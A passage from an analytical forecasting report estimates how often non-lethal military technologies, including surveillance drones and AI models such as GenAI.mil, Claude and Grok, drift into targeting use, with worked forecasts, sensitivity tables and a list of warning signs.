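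| Years after contract | Undecided buyers observed for that long | Decisions | Share still undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 (all except Belgium) | 1 (Britain) | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 | 3 (France, Spain, Italy) | 1 (France) | 83% × 2/3 = 56% |

Belgium isn't in the first row because it hadn't yet completed its second year. Germany and the Netherlands had, so they count in that row but not in later ones. By the fourth year only three buyers were left to observe, and one of them decided.

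The estimated chance of deciding within four years is therefore 44%. Dividing two decisions by seven buyers would have given 29%, because that treats Belgium's single year as a complete record. In the end, three of the seven (43%) decided within four years, with Germany the third. The estimate was this close partly by luck, because its second step depends on only three buyers. If France had waited one more year, the four-year estimate would have been 17%.

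For strikes up to 2026, the method does not change the share of buyers that struck within six years, which is 2 of 7, or 29%. Britain struck after two years and France after six, and every other buyer has been observed for at least seven.

### Why completed cases look fast

As with the C-47, an average that counts only completed changes leaves out the slow ones. At the end of 2020, the known European decisions had taken two and four years, an average of three. Once all seven buyers had decided, the average was six years.

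The effect is larger for strikes. The two countries that struck took an average of four years from contract to first strike. But two strikes in 60 years at risk imply an average wait of 30 years, if the rate is constant and every buyer eventually strikes. Neither figure is a good forecast for a particular country, because the four-year average describes countries that were already fighting and the 30-year average depends heavily on an assumption that may be false.

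The median of about five years for the aircraft that took on weapons between 1911 and 2001 measures only how long arming took when a military did arm an aircraft. Famous cases are useful for estimating that time. A determined office armed the Predator, a reconnaissance drone, within eight months of the order, so a forecaster should not assume that arming must take years.

Famous cases can't show how often arming happens, because each one adds one to both *k* and *n*. Adding the five other armed aircraft from that history (the Italian and French aeroplanes, the UH-1, the C-130 and the C-47) to the American roster would raise the count from 2 of 22 to 7 of 27, and the estimated share from 11% to 27%. These additions would provide no new information about ordinary drones, and a researcher could raise the estimate as high as they liked by adding more armed aircraft from military history.

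The famous cases may be misleading even about speed. Jumper's project was remarkable partly because it was quick, and a drone that an air force takes 15 years to arm is less likely to have a book written about it.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table below changes one assumption at a time for the European buyers.

| Assumption | Count | Estimated share | Rate per year | Chance within five years |
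|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, main count | 7 of 7 | 94% | 0.17 | 57% |
| Decisions, without Britain | 6 of 6 | 93% | 0.15 | 53% |
| Decisions, dating Italy's to 2012 | 7 of 7 | 94% | 0.21 | 65% |
| Decisions, with the clock starting at first service | 7 of 7 | 94% | 0.39 | 86% |
| Decisions, without buyers that wanted target acquisition | 5 of 5 | 92% | 0.15 | 52% |
| Strikes, main count | 2 of 7 | 31% | 0.03 | 15% |
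| Strikes, without Britain | 1 of 6 | 21% | 0.02 | 8% |

Britain is a borderline case. Excluding it barely changes the estimates for decisions but halves the rate of strikes, because Britain accounts for one of the two strikes.

Counting from first service makes the change look more than twice as fast, because it leaves out the years buyers spent waiting for delivery. In Belgium's case, that was nearly all of them. Germany decided on the change three years before its drone's first mission, so it contributes no time at risk. The longer count is more relevant to an engineer who wants to know how soon after signing a contract a project might change, though a drone crew might care more about the shorter one.

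Counting targeting support as lethal use changes which buyers belong in the group. General Atomics says Britain bought its Reapers for "target acquisition" as well as surveillance, and Janes reports the same of Belgium, which did not ask for weapons. The counting rules therefore exclude both countries. The other five all decided to arm their drones, and the estimates hardly change.

Italy may not count as a case of drift either. The Italian Chamber of Deputies' briefing *Schema di decreto ministeriale di approvazione del programma pluriennale di A/R* (2022) lists target acquisition among the existing missions of Italy's drones, in the same document that proposes arming them. But the briefing dates from 14 years after the purchase, so the drones may have taken on that role after Italy bought them. If so, Italy did drift, and it did so before it funded a missile. For large surveillance drones,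 then, the wider definition shows less drift than one might expect, because several buyers intended a lethal role from the start.

The estimates also depend on which cases are included. Switzerland, which ordered unarmed Hermes 900 reconnaissance drones from Israel in 2015, is not among the seven. If it has kept them unarmed and belongs in the group, the count falls to 7 of 8 and the estimated share to 83%. Including its 11 years without a change would lower the rate to 0.13 per year and the chance of a change within five years to 48%.

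### If the buyers influenced one another

The European buyers shared some of the work of arming their drones. Most recently, Belgium chose a missile that Britain's air force had already fitted to the same type of drone, Belgian Wings reports.

A crude way to allow for this is to count groups instead of countries. The four countries that shared weapons software (France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) count as one case, Britain and Belgium as another, and Germany, which leased its drones from Israel, as a third. The countries in all three cases decided to arm their drones. The estimated share falls only from 94% to 88%, but the interval widens from 71–100% to 46–100%.

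This grouping probably overstates how closely some countries' decisions were linked, because countries that shared software still held their own votes years apart. It also misses a link between Germany and the rest, since the invasion of Ukraine affected them all. If all seven had followed a single European trend, there would be only one independent case, and the estimate would be 75%, with an interval from 15% to 100%.

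## What do these rates imply for a military AI programme today?

An AI programme's chance of drifting into targeting depends mainly on how general the AI is. Within five years, the chance is perhaps 5% for a model that predicts helicopter repairs and about even for an all-purpose assistant such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. Both figures are based on a handful of cases and a good deal of judgement.

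### Carrying a rate over to AI

A forecaster first has to decide what would count as drift, then find the closest group of past cases, take its yearly rate, and multiply that rate by a factor for each important difference. Multiplying the rate is safer than multiplying the final chance. Doubling a 60% chance gives an impossible 120%, whereas doubling the rate behind it raises the chance to 84%.

One reason to expect faster drift is that software needs no new hardware. The record is consistent with this: Claude was being used for targeting support within about two years at most, while the armed aircraft took a median of about five. But Claude was added to an existing targeting system just before a war, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of software alone.

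There is better evidence that one model can do many jobs. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said under oath that the military had used xAI's Grok for work including targeting, planning, report writing, logistics forecasts, personnel management and medical supply (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) explains why language models adapt so easily. Engineers had to program an older system's goals in advance, but a commander could tell an agent (a language model that plans and acts in steps) that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask it to work out which. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents.

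Shared platforms are a weaker reason, because the documented movement is from targeting to other uses. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes targeting as the established use of the Maven Smart System, and proposes ammunition supply and flight planning as further uses for such software. An office tool could spread to targeting staff in the same way, but there is no public case of this.

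Unreliable output is the least supported reason to expect slower drift towards lethal use. It kept SWORDS from firing, but the military used Maven while more than half of its detections were wrong. Poor fit is a much stronger reason to expect slower drift in specialised models, which would need different data as well as a different purpose. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that logistics data is hard to get even for a logistics tool, because units keep it in slides and their own spreadsheets.

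Lack of demand also matters, especially where targeting staff already have a better tool. A shortage of computing power may matter too, because it would favour small, specialised models, which are harder to redirect. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that Stanley said in September "we don't have the capacity" to put AI into everything and that models should be the right size for their task.

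### Three worked forecasts

The forecasts start in December 2026. For the two software programmes, the event is the first use of the software to choose or locate something that the military then attacks. For the vehicle, it is a working armed version in the same army. The ranges show how the forecasts would change if the adjustments are too large or too small.

| Programme | Starting rate per year | Adjusted rate | Chance within two years | Chance within five years |
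|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2% (1–4%) | 5% (3–10%) |
| GenAI.mil | 0.58 | 0.14 | 25% (13–44%) | 51% (30–76%) |
| Supply or evacuation vehicle, army at peace | 0.025 | 0.05 | 10% (5–18%) | 22% (12–39%) |
| The same vehicle, army under invasion | 0.025 | 0.25 | 39% (22–63%) | 71% (46–92%) |

#### The maintenance model

The reference class is the Joint AI Center's four original projects, which had no known drift in a combined 4.7 years. A starting rate of zero would mean that drift could never happen, so the forecast adds half an event, as in the earlier estimates. This gives a starting rate of 0.5 ÷ 4.7, or about 0.11 events a year.

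The forecast divides that rate by ten because the model is so poorly suited to finding targets. The choice of ten is a judgement, and the forecast's range comes from dividing by five and by twenty instead.

The likelihood of drift depends on how a lethal role is defined. Suppose the model lists six F-16s as fit to fly, and Maven recommends one of them for a strike. The model has helped to choose the aircraft but not the target, so this does not count as drift. If helping to choose the aircraft counted, drift would be close to certain, because Maven already handles readiness data.

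A budget document or contract assigning the model to target development would settle the question. Researchers would have to track the model through any changes of owner or name.

#### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched the GenAI.mil platform on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, promised "a more efficient and battle-ready enterprise". In a video quoted by the journalist David Hollingworth, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the models could format documents and analyse imagery, and then spoke of making American forces "more lethal than ever before". Nobody promised to keep the platform out of lethal work, so it is at best a marginal case of a non-lethal technology becoming lethal.

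GenAI.mil's best-documented uses are clerical. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one of them. Harper reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. Graham (2026) gives a higher figure for the same week, more than 2 million users, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

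Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August. By September, versions of both were also available on Maven, a targeting system, so an engineer who works on either model doesn't need a forecast of whether it will reach one. It is still unclear whether anyone will use GenAI.mil itself for targeting.

The reference class is the four companies with Pentagon AI contracts from July 2025. Claude took about 20 months from first access to reported targeting support, using the midpoint of its possible range. Grok took at most 11 months from its contract, and ChatGPT at most 14. Gemini has gone 17 months without a known case. That is three events in a combined 62 months, or 0.58 per company per year. If ChatGPT's presence on Maven doesn't count as targeting support, the rate falls to 0.37.

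The forecast halves the rate because GenAI.mil doesn't handle classified information, which includes most intelligence about targets. MeriTalk reports that the Marine Corps may use it only for controlled unclassified information. The forecast halves the rate again because targeting staff already have Maven. The high end of the range halves the rate only once, and the low end halves it three times.

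The first of these brakes may not last. Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying the department will put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025) highlights an article reporting that American forces on deployment were using chatbot-style tools to analyse intelligence by April 2025.

A court filing, official statement or accident inquiry would settle this forecast if it named GenAI.mil as a system used to prepare a strike. Evidence about the use of Gemini or ChatGPT on another system would not count.

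#### The supply or evacuation vehicle

No one has published a list of military ground robots like the Pentagon's 2005 list of drones. The closest comparison is the eight drone types on that list that began unarmed and could carry at least 200 pounds, since a supply vehicle can also carry the weight of a weapon. The services armed two of the eight. If each type served for ten years, which is an invented figure, the rate is 2 ÷ (8 × 10), or 0.025 per type per year.

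The forecast doubles that rate because Ukrainian and Chinese forces have already shown how to arm small robots. For an army under invasion and short of infantry, it multiplies the doubled rate by five. The only measured precedent for such a jump is the fivefold rise in decisions by European drone buyers after 2020, so that precedent is only a rough guide to wartime improvisation.

A vehicle that carries only casualties and displays the red cross belongs near the bottom of either range, because it would lose its legal protection if it were armed. The forecast covers a model of vehicle, so the model counts as armed if any version of it is. Photographs, a firing test or purchase orders for gun mounts would establish whether an armed version exists, usually without much delay.

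### How late the public finds out

The clearest official account of Grok's military role came from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres in Mississippi. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department defended the turbines on national security grounds and submitted a sworn statement from Stanley. In it, Stanley placed Grok inside Maven, according to an AFP report in Space War, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

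Accounts differ on what Grok did. AFP quotes Stanley crediting Maven with helping American forces hit 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. Terrill (2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*) and Fields credit Grok itself. AFP's version is safer to rely on, because the military was still using Claude at the time. If Grok contributed from the first day, the disclosure came 107 days later.

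Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI told an appeals court in October that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". The company and the government both wanted to halt the case, which gave them a reason to exaggerate Grok's importance. They had much less reason to invent its use in targeting.

Such delays make drift look rarer and slower than it is. If news always took a year to come out, a forecasting question that closed after two years would capture only the first year's drift. At the European buyers' rate of decisions, 28% of programmes would drift within two years, but the public would know of drift in only 15%. A forecaster who correctly said 28% would therefore appear to have overestimated the risk. Over five years the figures would be 57% and 49%, so the distortion is greater for shorter forecasts.

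Disclosure also depends on which companies end up in disputes. Claude's role received unusual scrutiny because Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, and Grok's role became public because xAI's neighbours objected to its turbines. Google's Gemini may look more restrained partly because no similar dispute has exposed its classified uses.

One remedy is to ask separately what happened by a given date and what public evidence showed by then. Forecasters can score the second question immediately and leave the first open for several years. *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, drew 124 forecasters and a community forecast of 38%. Such a question is hard to score because an assassin has little reason to reveal how much of the attack the software controlled.

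### Existing forecasts on military AI

Most published forecasts concern autonomous weapons or disasters, so they can't replace the estimates above. In a Metaculus question opened on 19 May 2025, 17 forecasters predicted when a G-20 country will deploy "fully-autonomous, no human-in-the-loop lethal military AI weapon systems". Their median was May 2031, and the middle half of their forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037.

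On 25 November 2021, Metaculus opened the question *Will the United States sign a Treaty*, on whether the country would sign a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" before 2031. Its 48 forecasters put the chance at 5%. American opposition to binding rules at the November 2026 talks is consistent with that forecast.

The Manifold market *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* stood at 11% on very little trading. It resolves to yes only if there is credible reporting by 31 December 2026 that generative AI "autonomously authorized and executed a successful lethal strike against a human target". Helping an officer choose a target, as Claude reportedly did in Iran, would not count.

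Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, how likely AI was to cause a single event that killed 50 or more people, or did $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), found that respondents most often expected the cause to be infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. A military AI programme could drift into lethal use without causing such an event.

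In *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge*, Anthony (2018) asked forecasters in July 2018 how many of these companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The crowd of 96 forecasters expected about six, and the answer was two. This is only one question, but the forecasters overestimated the companies' restraint.

Forecasts of military technology itself have been more accurate. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, collected predictions from the 1990s about 2020 and asked ten technologists to judge them. On average, they rated the predictions 76% true, with 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones. But those predictions were about what would become possible, which is easier to forecast than when a government will permit it. The ratings also don't account for developments that nobody predicted.

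### Warning signs

A sign is more useful if it appears early, is public and rarely occurs in programmes that stay harmless. No sign does well on all three counts, so the order below is a judgement.

1. **Budget wording.** New money for targeting, weapon mounts or work with artillery can appear years before an attack. Germany's 2018 drone lease paid for weapons preparation four years before parliament approved missiles. General talk of "lethality" means little, because the Pentagon uses it for almost everything.
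2. **Transfer to an operations staff.** Maven moved into an Army corps' targeting exercises about two years before its use in Ukraine. A new owner can also change a programme's purpose without changing its software.
3. **Links to fire-control systems.** These are the systems that aim weapons and release them. A connection to one is stronger evidence than a transfer of staff, but it usually comes later and the details are often secret.
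4. **Changed supplier terms.** A deleted ban on military use used to be informative. Now that the Pentagon wants "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts, the clause says little about a particular programme. The permitted uses can also change while the contract stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that only Pentagon policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons.
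5. **Live-fire exercises.** These are hard to misread, but by then the lethal capability usually exists. An army that improvises in an emergency may skip them altogether.

### Is drift the normal outcome?

The best argument that a military AI programme is likely to become lethal starts with incentives. Commanders want whatever helps them find and hit targets, and suppliers want larger contracts. All seven European drone buyers eventually decided to arm their aircraft, despite years of political resistance in some countries. Three of the four AI companies had models on a targeting system within about two years of access, and the fourth may have an undisclosed case.

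The opposing argument is that most military work has nothing to do with choosing targets. Half a million people use GenAI.mil almost daily, far more than could plausibly work on strikes. None of the Joint AI Center's early projects is known to have moved from non-lethal to lethal use. The Belfer Center describes DART, software from the late 1980s, as a tool for planning the transport of people and supplies. Targeting staff can also buy tools designed for their work, as the Army did when it bought the Switchblade instead of arming the Raven.

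The forecasts support each argument, but for different programmes. Within five years, drift is more likely than not for the vehicle in an invaded country, about as likely as not for GenAI.mil, unlikely for the vehicle in peacetime, and very unlikely for the maintenance model.

Both arguments can also be right about the same military. If it runs 80 specialised programmes like the maintenance model and 20 general assistants like GenAI.mil, the forecasts imply that about 4 of the specialised programmes and 10 of the assistants would drift within five years. Most of its AI would stay administrative, even though half of its assistants would drift.

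Later evidence could show that these estimates are wrong. If cases are independent, a 5% rate implies only about a 1% chance that three or more of ten maintenance models drift within five years. Under the same assumption, the chance that none of five comparable assistants drift is only about 3% if the 51% figure is right. Researchers would need access to classified records, or several more years of disclosures, before concluding that none had drifted.
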